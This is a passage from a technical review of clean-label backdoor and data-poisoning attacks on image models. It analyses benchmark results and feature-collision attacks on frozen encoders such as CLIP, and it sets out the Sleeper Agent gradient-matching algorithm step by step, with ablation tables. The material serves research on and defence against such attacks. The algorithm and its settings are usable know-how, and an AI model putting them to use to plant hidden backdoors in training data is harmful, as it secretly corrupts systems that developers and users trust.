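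Convex Polytope, another attack in the benchmark, gives a better comparison because it had used ResNet-18 from the start. It places several poisons so that the features of one chosen photograph are a weighted average of the poisons' features. Its success rose from 88% to 100% when the pretraining data were separate, so the benchmark gives little evidence that overlapping data explained the original results.

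### Results under the standard rules

Schwarzschild and colleagues also set common rules for comparing attacks. They fixed ε at 8 and let backdoor attacks use any 5 by 5 patch. For the tests with frozen features on CIFAR-10, they pretrained the networks on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images, 250 from each class. The attacker could change 25 of these, a tenth of the target class. The attacker received the weights of one ResNet-18, which the victim also used in the white-box test. In the black-box test, the victim used one of two other architectures. For the from-scratch test, the attacker could change 500 of the full 50,000 images.

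The rules were similar for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The networks learned their features from the first 100 classes, and the victim fine-tuned them on the other 100. The attacker could supply 250 poisons, half of the target class.

The table compares the hidden-trigger attack with two attacks that use no trigger and each target a single photograph. One is the method from *Poison Frogs*. The other, Bullseye Polytope, improves on Convex Polytope by keeping the photograph's features near the centre of the poisons' features.

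| Test | Hidden trigger | *Poison Frogs* method | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 10.0% | 22.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | 9.5% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 2.67% | 1.33% | 2.33% |
| TinyImageNet, white-box | 3.0% | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| TinyImageNet, black-box | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10.5% |
| TinyImageNet, from scratch | 0.0% | 4.0% | 44.0% |

In the white-box tests, the hidden-trigger attack succeeded only 10.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on TinyImageNet, even though the features were known to the attacker and could not change. Changing features therefore cannot explain these low rates. Bullseye Polytope reached 85% and 100% under the same rules, so they were not too strict for every attack. Its task is easier, though, because the attacker knows exactly which photograph the model will classify. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) also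 found a wide gap between attacks when it reran the white-box CIFAR-10 test with 500 poisons and 20 trials per setting. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials and the *Poison Frogs* method in 15% to 35%. The rerun did not include the hidden-trigger attack.

The 10.0% figure is also uncertain, because an appendix to the benchmark reports 2.0% in the white-box case and 4.0% in the black-box case for the same CIFAR-10 tests. Adding more poisons did not help. With the training set still at 2,500 images, success was 7% with 50 poisons, 2% with 100, and 10% with 250, at which point every image of the target class was a poison.

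The fine-tuned ResNet-18 classified about 80% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, roughly 2% of images would be classified as the target class without any attack. A true attack success rate of 10% would therefore indicate a weak backdoor, since a rate of 2% would be expected with no backdoor.

The from-scratch result has a smaller discrepancy. The appendix lists 0% for ResNet-18, 4% for MobileNetV2 and 1% for VGG11, which average 1.67%, not 2.67%. At either rate, the attack almost never worked, and Souri and colleagues later measured a similar 4.09%.

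### How much is due to moving features?

The single-change tests isolate the effects of ε, patch size, augmentation and architecture, but not the effect of letting the features change, because the victim kept them frozen in all of these tests. Comparing the white-box and from-scratch scores doesn't isolate that effect either, because the from-scratch test also had 20 times as many images and poisons and included two architectures that the attacker had not seen.

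A closer comparison is possible because Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran the white-box test with 500 poisons among 50,000 images, the same numbers as in the from-scratch test. The victim used a ResNet-18 in these results:

| Attack | Frozen features | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| *Poison Frogs* method | 18% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | 4% | 0% |

The method from *Poison Frogs* worked in about a sixth of trials with frozen features and never from scratch, as expected from the argument about moving features. The training schedules also differed, so even this comparison is imperfect. Under these rules, the hidden-trigger attack's success rate was only 4% with frozen features, which left little room for it to fall, and the drop to 0% from scratch could easily be chance.

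The evidence that the attack fails from scratch is strong, but the evidence about why comes mostly from related attacks. Attacks of this family can also sometimes succeed even though the victim's features change during training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of the from-scratch trials on TinyImageNet, where attacker and victim both used VGG16. There were only 25 trials, but Han and colleagues later measured 30% in a similar test. Perhaps two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same training data learn features similar enough for some collisions to carry over. The hidden-trigger attack still failed in all 25 trials.

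On CIFAR-10, the most successful attack against models trained from scratch was Witches' Brew, which uses gradient matching instead of feature collision. Its success rate was 26.0%, ten times that of the hidden-trigger attack.

### One image per trial

The benchmark measures success somewhat differently from Saha and colleagues, who tested each poisoned ImageNet model on 1,000 patched images. Each benchmark trial tests the poisoned model on a single image, so a score of 10% means that ten of 100 models misclassified their one test image as the target class.

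If the images are a random sample, this gives a fair estimate of the average. It cannot show whether every model had a weak backdoor or a few models had a strong one. The difference matters because an attacker who can choose the class pair may do far better than the average, as the differences between class pairs in the ImageNet tests suggest.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a similar average hides wide variation in the success of attacks without a trigger. They ran gradient matching against the first 100 aeroplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, trying to move each picture into each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack always worked in 58.67% of the 900 cases, and it worked less than 40% of the time in 17.44%. Images that a clean model had classified correctly throughout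 training were the hardest to attack. They left out backdoor attacks because they expect the success of those to depend more on the choice of trigger than on the image.

### Encoders that nobody retrains

Training from scratch protects well against the original attack, but many people who build image systems train only a small classifier on top of a large public encoder, a network that turns images into features. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) reports that practitioners with limited budgets increasingly work this way. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) describes the same method for recognising dividing cells in medical images.

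CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, is one of the best-known encoders. Developers typically keep it frozen when they build it into other systems, as *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out. The white-box test would be unrealistic for a private network, but it matches the ordinary situation for these systems.

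The attack needs known, frozen features, but the benchmark shows that these may not be enough. Later tests by Subramanya and colleagues on frozen vision transformers are more encouraging for an attacker, but they used hundreds of poisons. How well the attack would work on CLIP with a small patch and a few dozen poisons is unknown.

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) at least shows that feature collisions work on encoders of this kind. It attacked LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures and processes them with a frozen version of CLIP. The researchers slightly changed photographs of Joe Biden so that their features matched those of photographs of Donald Trump, and paired them with accurate captions about Biden. After fine-tuning on these, the model tended to identify new photographs of Trump as Biden. With ε at 8, as few as 50 poisons added to 3,500 clean examples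 were enough. Poisons made on two other vision-language models also worked, so the attacker did not always need the victim's exact model.

*Shadowcast* has no trigger and affects every picture of the chosen person. This makes the attacker's task simpler in one respect, because the poisoned images imitate something the encoder already represents well. A random coloured patch may change the features much less.

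A more recent attack puts its trigger in the text. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score generated pictures so that an image generator can learn what people prefer. These models had a frozen CLIP or BLIP encoder (BLIP is another network trained on pictures and text) and a small trained head. For prompts about fruit, for example, the attacker takes a good picture without strawberries and changes it until its features match those of a picture with strawberries. Human annotators prefer the changed picture to a worse one, and the head learns from their choice to give strawberry features a high score when the prompt mentions fruit.

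With 2% poisoned data and an ε of 8, the poisoned reward models preferred the attacker's concept in 88% to 100% of test pairs, depending on the concept and the encoder, compared with 8% to 56% for the clean models. Duan and colleagues also found that the distance between the matched features dropped sharply up to an ε of about 8 and then levelled off, so small pixel changes can bring the features much closer together on these encoders. This is not a hidden-trigger attack, because the trigger phrase appears in the poisoned training prompts.

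The recent attack most similar to the original is in speech recognition. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) describes recordings from the target class that are made to resemble source recordings with a trigger added. The attacker computes the features with the victim model's own extractor, so this attack also assumes full knowledge of the extractor.

No one appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of the patch attack itself on frozen CLIP or on DINO, a family of encoders that Meta trained on unlabelled images. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), which covers poisoned data for pretrained encoders, evaluates a defence against seven attacks on the fine-tuning data, but none of them is a hidden-trigger attack.

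An attacker would also have to guess which encoder the victim uses, but could rely less on that guess by making each poison collide under several encoders. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried this with the single-photograph method from *Poison Frogs*. With 100 poisons, using several networks to make them raised black-box success from 5% to 33% but lowered white-box success from 59% to 40%. They report no such test for the hidden-trigger attack.

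## Sleeper Agent: making poisons for networks trained from scratch

Feature collision needs features that the attacker can compute in advance, which isn't possible when the network is trained from scratch. Sleeper Agent (Souri et al., NeurIPS 2022) therefore chooses pixel changes for their effect on the model's weights instead of matching features.

### A training problem inside the attacker's problem

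The value of a set of poisons depends on the model that someone later trains on them. The attacker therefore faces two optimisation problems, one nested in the other. Souri and colleagues write this two-level (or bilevel) problem as

minimise over δ: L_adv(θ(δ)), where L_adv(θ) is the average of ℓ(F(s̃; θ), t) over source images

subject to: θ(δ) = argmin_θ Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

F(x; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ on image x, ℓ is the loss on one image, t is the target class and s̃ is, as before, a patched source image. The training set consists of images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. The attacker adds a change δᵢ to M of these images, altering no pixel value by more than ε.

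The lower line describes the victim, who looks for weights that fit the poisoned data. The upper line describes the attacker, whose loss L_adv is small when the model classifies patched source images as the target class. The attacker controls only δ, which affects L_adv only by changing the weights the victim's training produces.

Without the pixel limit, the attacker could turn some of the poisons into patched source images labelled with the target class, as in BadNets. The limit prevents this, so the attacker has to find small changes that have a similar effect on training.

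### Why the exact solution is out of reach

To improve the poisons by gradient descent, the attacker needs to know how a small change to one pixel would alter L_adv after the victim has finished training. For simple models such as logistic regression, the training loss has a single lowest point, and early poisoning attacks could calculate how a change to the training data would move it. A deep network has no such single solution. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the victim took about 31,000 training steps, each starting from the weights left by the step before, so the effect of one pixel runs through all of them.

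Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, derive an exact gradient for a closely related attack. Applied to the problem above, it reads

dL_adv/dδ = −Gᵀ H⁻¹ a

where a is the gradient of L_adv with respect to the weights. G describes how the training gradient changes with the poisons' pixels, and H, the Hessian, describes how it changes with the weights. The formula requires the exact minimum of the training loss and the inverse of H. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so H would have more than 100 trillion entries.

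The attacker could instead differentiate backwards through every training step. Souri and colleagues called this intractable for deep networks, but *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) has since made it feasible. The method saves a few snapshots of the model and reruns the stretches of training between them. For a run of 1,024 steps, it could keep about 64 snapshots at a time and train the model roughly three times over to get one gradient.

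Engstrom and colleagues found that exact gradients through standard training are often infinite and of little use for improving the data. They got useful gradients by fixing every random choice and modifying the network and its training so that the trained model responded more smoothly to changes in the data. They could then alter training images to reduce a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack of that kind reduced it only to 91%. A hidden-trigger attacker cannot make a victim train this way and does not know the victim's random starting weights.

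As a compromise, an earlier attack called MetaPoison simulates two training steps and differentiates through them. This still takes a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate that the full MetaPoison attack on CIFAR-10, which averages over 24 surrogate models, takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs (passes through the training data) of normal training.

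### Matching the direction of one training step

Sleeper Agent replaces the two-level problem with one that involves only a single training step. This technique, gradient matching, comes from *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al.), which used it without a trigger to make a model misclassify one chosen photograph.

Suppose the surrogate model has weights θ. Let g be the gradient of the training loss on the poisons, and let a again be the gradient of the attacker's loss. Each gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step on the poisons with learning rate α moves the weights from θ to θ − αg. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

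L_adv(θ − αg) ≈ L_adv(θ) − α(g · a)

The dot product g · a comes from multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If it is positive, a step that helps the model fit correctly labelled photographs also lowers the attacker's loss. The dot product equals ‖g‖ ‖a‖ cos γ, where γ is the angle between the gradients, so it is positive whenever that angle is less than 90 degrees. The attacker therefore adjusts the poisons' pixels to minimise

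A = 1 − (g · a) / (‖g‖ ‖a‖)

This cosine objective is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

Gradient matching is closely related to the exact formula. If an attacker simply maximised g · a at fixed weights, the loss to minimise would be −g · a, and its gradient with respect to the pixels would be −Gᵀa, which is the exact gradient without H⁻¹. Gradient matching therefore accounts for how the pixels affect the current training step but ignores how the weights respond over the rest of training.

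Dividing by the lengths makes the objective depend only on the gradients' directions. Geiping and colleagues chose this objective because gradient lengths vary greatly during training, so poisons could not match them throughout. When they minimised the squared distance between the gradients instead, their single-photograph attack's success rate fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. Squared distance worked better only on unusually narrow networks.

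### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights and the attacker's gradient is a = (3, 4). Before the attacker changes any pixels, the base images have the gradient g = (4, −3). The dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so A is 1, and training on these images has no first-order effect on the attacker's loss.

The attacker now changes the pixels until the gradient is g = (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both gradients have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and A is 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step changes the weights by (−0.04, −0.03) and lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.24.

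Another set of poisons might have the gradient (0.4, 0.3). It points the same way, so A is still 0.04, but the same training step would lower the attacker's loss by only 0.024. Both sets get the same score under the cosine objective, even though the first lowers the loss ten times as much. This is a reason to start from images with large gradients.

### Where the trigger goes

The trigger enters this calculation only through a. The attacker pastes the patch onto source-class photographs, passes them through the surrogate model and computes the gradient that would make the model assign them to the target class. The attacker keeps these patched photographs private and releases only the poisons.

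The pixel changes still depend on the trigger and can contain a trace of it. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, used gradient matching with real objects as triggers. When they amplified the pixel changes, they could make out the shapes of sunglasses, a fake beard and a tennis ball.

They also tested whether the poisons carried information about the source class, in this case one person's face. They deleted all photographs of that person from the training data, relabelled the poisons as that person and trained a new model from scratch. The model recognised 75% of real photographs of the person and did not mistake any of 200 other faces for theirs. The poisons for this test had an ε of 32, twice the limit in Souri and colleagues' main experiments.

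Souri and colleagues did not report similar tests for their coloured patches. Their poisons may also contain faint traces of the patch, but an inspector would find no copy of it.

### From one photograph to a whole class

Gradient matching did not obviously suit backdoors, because *Witches' Brew* worked less well when the attacker targeted more photographs. With poisons making up 1% of CIFAR-10, its success rate was 90% for one photograph, 65% for two and 36.25% for four. Each photograph had its own gradient, and the same poisons had to match all of them.

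Souri and colleagues estimate the attacker's gradient by averaging over many patched source images from the training set, so that the attack covers a whole class. These images share a class and a patch, so the parts of their gradients specific to one background or pose probably tend to cancel out, while the parts that connect the patch with the target class add up. The four photographs in *Witches' Brew* shared a class but had no common patch.

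### The algorithm

With the settings that Souri and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train a surrogate model on clean data for 40 epochs.
2. Compute the training gradient of each target-class image on the surrogate, and choose the 500 images with the longest gradients as base images.
3. Give each base image a random starting change within the limit ε.
4. Compute the attacker's gradient from patched source images and the training gradient from the poisons. Shift the poisons' pixels slightly to reduce A, keeping every change within ε.
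5. Repeat step 4 until there have been 250 updates. After updates 50, 100, 150 and 200, retrain the surrogate on the whole training set, including the current poisons, and continue with its new weights.
6. Release the poisons.

Sleeper Agent updates the pixels with signed Adam. Adam is a common version of gradient descent that smooths each update using earlier ones. The signed version keeps only the direction of the change to each pixel value.

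The attacker also has to prepare for the victim's data augmentation, so the algorithm randomly crops and mirrors the poisons before computing their gradient. Geiping and colleagues had found that their own attack succeeded every time when the victim used no augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim did. Applying the same kind of augmentation while making the poisons raised the success rate to 91.25%.

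Retraining requires more data and computation. Basic gradient matching needs only the images to be poisoned, examples of what the model should misclassify, and one trained network, which the attacker may be able to download. To retrain, the attacker also needs the victim's other training data or a good substitute, and four rounds of retraining on CIFAR-10 add 160 epochs.

### What each addition contributed

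Souri and colleagues tested the additions on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, an ε of 16, and a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim. They always trained the victim from new random weights.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch fixed in the bottom-right corner | 19.25% |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and surrogate retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions and selected base images | 63.49% |
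| Random positions, retraining and selection | 85.27% |

The figures have standard errors of 3 to 6 percentage points. Retraining and selection therefore clearly help, but the gap between 59.42% and 63.49% is too small to show which helps more.

Random patch positions raised success from 19.25% to 33.95%. This is unexpected because a pattern that is always in the same place should be easier for a network to learn. Souri and colleagues do not explain the result. Averaging over positions may remove parts of the attacker's gradient that depend on one location, leaving a direction that works on more victims. If the patches also moved at test time, they would have covered part of the object more often than patches in a corner, making the images easier to misclassify.

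**Retraining the surrogate** raised success from 33.95% to 59.42%. The first surrogate has seen only clean images, but the victim will also learn from the poisons, so poisons that suit the clean surrogate may work less well once a model starts adapting to them. By retraining, the attacker can see how a model responds to the current poisons and correct for that in the next updates.

**Choosing base images with large gradients** raised the attack's success rate from 33.95% to 63.49%. With the usual loss for classifiers, the size of an image's gradient depends largely on how far the model's output is from the correct label. If the surrogate model gives a photograph of a French bulldog a 99% probability of being a French bulldog, the error is 1% and the gradient is small. At 60%, the error is 40 times as large, so an attacker who poisons that photograph starts with an image that has more influence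 on training.

Retraining alone added about 25 percentage points, selection alone added about 30, and the two together added 51. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the two methods probably address mostly different weaknesses.

In a further test, Souri and colleagues kept random positions and selection and varied only the number of times they retrained the surrogate:

| Number of retrainings | Attack success rate |
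|---|---|
| 0 | 63.49% |
| 2 | 70.66% |
| 4 | 85.27% |
| 8 | 86.48% |

With standard errors of about 6 points, the first two results are hard to tell apart, but four retrainings were clearly better than none. Going from four to eight doubled the amount of retraining for almost no gain. With four, most trials had success rates above 95%, but a minority with much lower rates brought the average down to 85.27%.

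The attacker can also make the poisons on several surrogates with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Without retraining, this raised the success rate from 63.49% with one surrogate to 74.81% with four. Retraining a single surrogate four times did better, at 85.27%, and using four surrogates as well raised it only slightly more, to 88.45%. Accounting for how the poisons change a model seems to help more than averaging over models that were not trained on them.

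On ImageNet, retraining the surrogate twice raised the success rate from 22% to 44%. The poisons made up 0.05% of the training images, and the standard errors were again about 6 points. The attack started from a downloaded network, but each retraining took 80 epochs on more than a million photographs. This requires far more computation than the basic method, which Geiping and colleagues used to poison ImageNet in less than four hours of graphics-card time.

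### Why should the alignment last?

The first-order expansion applies to one small step from one set of weights. With four retrainings, the attacker optimises the poisons at five sets of weights, each taken from the end of a surrogate's training. The victim starts from random weights and passes through tens of thousands of other sets of weights. The expansion does not guarantee that the gradients stay aligned throughout this training.

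Geiping and colleagues prove a result about whole training runs, but it assumes lasting alignment. Let h be the gradient of the complete training loss, including the clean images, and let λ be a bound on how quickly the attacker's gradient can change as the weights move. According to their proof, a training step lowers the attacker's loss if

αλ < cos γ · ‖a‖ / ‖h‖

where γ is now the angle between a and h. (The main text of the paper prints the ratio of lengths upside down.) If steps keep meeting a slightly stricter version of this condition and the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive value, the attacker's gradient shrinks to zero. The attacker's loss then stops changing, although it need not be low.

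Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that lasting alignment is their strongest assumption, since the attacker optimises for it only at selected weights. The theorem also concerns all the training data, but the attacker controls only the poisons. If 1% of the training images are poisons and the victim trains in batches of 128, each batch contains between one and two poisons on average, and more than a quarter of the batches contain none.

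In the example with two weights, suppose a batch has one poison with the gradient (4, 3) and 99 clean images whose gradients average (−0.1, −0.1). The sum is (−5.9, −6.9), and its dot product with the attacker's gradient (3, 4) is −45.3. Training on this batch raises the attacker's loss, even though the poison's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the attacker's. If the clean gradients averaged only (−0.02, −0.01), the sum would be (2.02, 2.01) and the dot product 14.1, so training on the batch would lower the attacker's loss.

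There are still reasons to expect some alignment to last. Without a pixel limit, a poison could be an exact copy of a patched source image, and its target-class label would make it produce the attacker's gradient at any weights. A small ε allows only a partial imitation, but different networks may respond similarly to any visual patterns the poison shares with the patched image. The poisons and the patched images in the attacker's loss also have the same label, so both gradients push up the target class's score.

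### What the alignment plots show

Souri and colleagues trained ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs and plotted the cosine similarity between the poisons' gradient and the attacker's gradient. They compared the full attack with a version without selection or retraining. For a clean model, they used ordinary target-class images instead of poisons, as a baseline for how much alignment comes from the shared label. The full attack had much higher alignment than the weaker version, consistent with its higher success rate (85.27% versus 33.95%).

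The plot supports the idea that poisons made on one model can stay aligned while another model trains. But it covers only the poisons' gradient, so it cannot show whether they outweighed the clean images. It also leaves out the gradient's length, and once the victim fits the poisons well, they may have almost no influence even if their gradient's direction matches closely. Because the full attack included both selection and retraining, the plot does not show how much each improved the alignment.

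Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because alignment should help create the backdoor and a working backdoor may increase alignment. A victim network that has learned to associate the patch with the target class will process patched source images and poisons more similarly, which would bring their gradients closer together.

*Witches' Brew* plots a measurement that includes the clean images, though for an attack on a single photograph. Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine between the attacker's gradient and the gradient of each training batch, and averaged it within each epoch. Early in training, the average was positive for both the clean and the poisoned model. It then turned negative for the clean model, as ordinary training worked against the attacker, but stayed positive for the poisoned one. The poisons were therefore enough to keep the average positive across the training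 data as a whole. Souri and colleagues did not publish the same measurement for a backdoor.

### Testing the objective against feature matching

Stronger evidence for gradient matching comes from experiments that change only the attack's objective. Geiping and colleagues did this for single photographs and networks trained from scratch. On a ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 1.25% for the feature-collision objective from *Poison Frogs* and 3.75% for the one from Bullseye Polytope. MetaPoison, run with its own full method, reached 42.5%. On a small six-layer network with an ε of 32, the *Poison Frogs* objective reached 52.5% and the Bullseye Polytope objective 78.75%, compared with 86.25% for gradient matching. How much feature collision suffers when features change during training therefore depends on the network.

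Dao, Doan and Wong compared the two approaches both when the network's features stayed fixed and when they changed during training. They used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, photographs of cats with a tennis ball or a phone as the trigger, and about 30 poisons, which made up a tenth of the target class. Their feature-matching method brings the average features of the poisons close to the average features of the trigger photographs, whereas Saha and colleagues matched images in pairs.

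| Trigger | Layers trained by the victim | Feature matching | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | Last layer only | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Tennis ball | All layers | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| Phone | Last layer only | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| Phone | All layers | 32.2% | 61.5% |

The methods were about equally effective when the features were frozen, but gradient matching was clearly more effective when the victim trained every layer. This would be expected if its advantage comes from accounting for changes in the earlier layers. However, gradient matching also became less effective when the features could change, and each result averages only three trials.

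Dao and colleagues also addressed the mismatch between the few sets of weights the attacker uses and the many the victim's network passes through in training. They saved the surrogate's weights at regular intervals during training and drew from these when making the poisons, which therefore had to work at early and middle stages as well as at the end. In a direct comparison, their version succeeded 74.2% of the time with the tennis ball, against 62.9% for Sleeper Agent, and 65.5% with the phone, against 51.1%. They also changed the attacker's loss and how they limited the pixel changes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the saved weights. The victims fine-tuned a pretrained network, so it is unclear how much the method would help against a network trained from random weights.

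## How well Sleeper Agent works

The main test of Sleeper Agent used CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons (1% of the training set), an ε of 16 and an 8 by 8 pixel patch. Souri and colleagues ran it on ResNet-18, the compact MobileNetV2 and the older VGG11, and averaged 24 runs for each network, with source and target classes drawn at random. The tests were grey-box, and the surrogate and the victim also shared the same training set, optimiser, batch size and starting learning rate.

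| | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
| Patched source images still classified correctly | 12.96% | 21.09% | 17.97% |
| Accuracy on all clean images, clean model | 92.31% | 88.19% | 89.00% |
| Accuracy on all clean images, poisoned model | 92.16% | 88.03% | 88.70% |
| Accuracy on clean source images, clean model | 92.36% | 88.55% | 90.62% |
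| Accuracy on clean source images, poisoned model | 91.50% | 87.79% | 89.45% |

The poisons lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy on unpatched source-class images fell by about one point, which is within the margin of error, so a victim who checked that class separately probably wouldn't notice the drop.

The first two rows add up to between 93% and 98%, so the models put only 2% to 7% of the patched images in one of the eight remaining classes. The patch therefore usually led to the attacker's chosen answer rather than some other wrong answer.

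Success rates varied widely between runs. The averages have standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points, which over 24 runs implies a standard deviation of almost 30. Souri and colleagues write that success ranged from nearly all patched images to very few, depending heavily on the two classes, so an attacker who needs a particular pair can't rely on the average. They suggest that in some classes the object is so large that it dominates the picture even with a patch on it.

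The pattern on the patch mattered much less. When Souri and colleagues generated a new random patch for every run, the success rate on ResNet-18 was 82.05%, close to the 85.27% for their usual patch. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, changing the pattern had reduced the original attack's success rate from 69% to 51%.

### Fewer poisons, smaller changes and smaller patches

The attack still worked with far fewer poisons. The table gives results for ResNet-18, and the last column is 100% minus the other two results.

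| Poisons | Share of the training set | Attack success rate | Patched images classified correctly | Patched images put in another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.71% | 61.04% | 14.25% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.76% | 40.07% | 10.17% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.48% | 22.77% | 4.75% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 81.44% | 15.88% | 2.68% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 85.27% | 12.96% | 1.77% |

The paper gives the share for 400 poisons as 0.6%, but 400 of 50,000 is 0.8%. Doubling the number of poisons from 50 to 100 doubled the success rate, while the last 100 added only about 4 percentage points. With 100 poisons, just 2% of the target class, the model misclassified half of the patched images as the attacker wanted.

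The last column also gives a rough idea of how often the patch causes errors just by covering the object. Souri and colleagues don't report how clean models classify patched images, but with 50 poisons, the poisoned model put 14.25% of them in the eight classes that were neither source nor target, an average of about 1.8% per class. If ordinary confusion also sent about 1.8% to the target class, it would explain only a small part of the 24.71%.

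Tighter limits on the pixel changes weakened the attack considerably:

| ε | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 37.32% |
| 10 | 55.75% |
| 12 | 63.31% |
| 14 | 78.03% |
| 16 | 85.27% |

Souri and colleagues ran these tests because earlier research had found that people can spot poisoned images by eye. Halving ε to make the poisons harder to see cuts the success rate by more than half. The success rate of the original attack on frozen features fell much less, from 69% to 59% in the benchmark. This may be because small pixel changes are enough to match features in a network the attacker already has, while a network trained from scratch will respond only to patterns that many different networks pick up, which may need larger changes.

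There is less evidence on patch size. On CIFAR-10, a 6 by 6 patch gave a success rate of 64.78%, but Souri and colleagues also raised ε to 20 for that test. The smaller patch would probably have done worse at the usual ε of 16. The benchmark's standard rules allow an ε of only 8 and a 5 by 5 patch, and Souri and colleagues report no result under both limits together. Sleeper Agent would probably score lower under those rules than the 37.32% they report at an ε of 8.

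### When the attacker does not know the architecture

The black-box tests used the same budget and an ε of 16, but none of the surrogates had the victim's architecture. An attacker can prepare for this by making the poisons on an ensemble, which uses gradients from several surrogates. Ensembles of identical architectures had helped only modestly once the attacker also retrained the surrogates, but ensembles of different architectures helped far more against an unfamiliar network.

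The averages below are recalculated from the individual results, because three of the four printed in the paper are slightly off.

| Surrogates | Victim ResNet-18 | Victim MobileNetV2 | Victim VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, retrained four times | – | 29.10% | 31.96% | 30.53% |
| Two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 | 70.30% | – | 46.48% | 58.39% |
| Four networks of the two architectures the victim does not use | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% | 53.60% |
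| Six networks, including the victim's architecture | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% | 73.70% |

Poisons made with a single ResNet-18 worked on about 30% of patched images when the victim used a different architecture, compared with 85% when it used another ResNet-18. With four surrogates of two other architectures, the average rose to 53.60% without any retraining. Variety among the surrogates seems to matter more than retraining when the attacker has to guess the victim's architecture. The paper doesn't test a retrained mixed ensemble, which would show whether the two gains add up.

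The 70.30% in the second row comes from an easier test than it seems, because ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18. The 46.48% on VGG11 is a better guide to how well those poisons would work on an unrelated design.

Transfer between networks also depended on the direction. Poisons made on VGG11 succeeded 57.47% of the time against ResNet-18, while poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded only 31.96% of the time against VGG11. Souri and colleagues ran the first test to simulate an attacker whose surrogate is weaker than the victim's network. They don't explain the difference or report standard errors for the black-box results.

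All of these attackers still trained their surrogates on the victim's dataset, CIFAR-10, and chose their base images from it, so the tests don't cover an attacker who has only a substitute dataset.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues changed 500 images, which they describe as 0.05% of the training set. The attack succeeded on 44% of patched images with ResNet-18 and 41% with MobileNetV2, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

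An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so 500 poisons make up about 38% of the target class, compared with 10% in the main CIFAR-10 test.

Each result is also an average of only four runs. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the 44% corresponds to 88 of 200 patched pictures, drawn from four pairs of classes. The standard error is 6.73 percentage points, which makes the smaller comparisons hard to read:

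| Poisons | ε | Patch size | Attack success rate, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 25 × 25 | 38.00% |
| 500 | 16 | 30 × 30 | 44.00% |
| 500 | 16 | 45 × 45 | 50.50% |
| 500 | 24 | 25 × 25 | 52.00% |
| 500 | 8 | 30 × 30 | 28.00% |
| 250 | 16 | 30 × 30 | 27.33% |

Larger patches and larger pixel changes gave higher success rates, as on CIFAR-10, but the increases from 38% to 44% to 50.5% could be due to chance. Halving either ε or the number of poisoned images lowered the success rate to just over 25%.

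The poisoned ImageNet models were less accurate on clean images than the unpoisoned models. ResNet-18 dropped from 69.76% to 67.84% and MobileNetV2 from 71.88% to 68.60%. The training recipe is a more likely cause than the poisons, though if the poisons were responsible, a careful victim might notice the drop. Souri and colleagues started their attack from pretrained networks in torchvision, a public software library, then trained the victim models themselves for 80 epochs. They give standard errors only for the poisoned models, which suggests that the clean figures are the accuracies of the downloaded networks. On CIFAR-10, a much larger share of poisons reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.15 points. To measure the poisons' effect on accuracy on ImageNet, someone would have to train clean networks with the same 80-epoch recipe.

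### Poisons from every class

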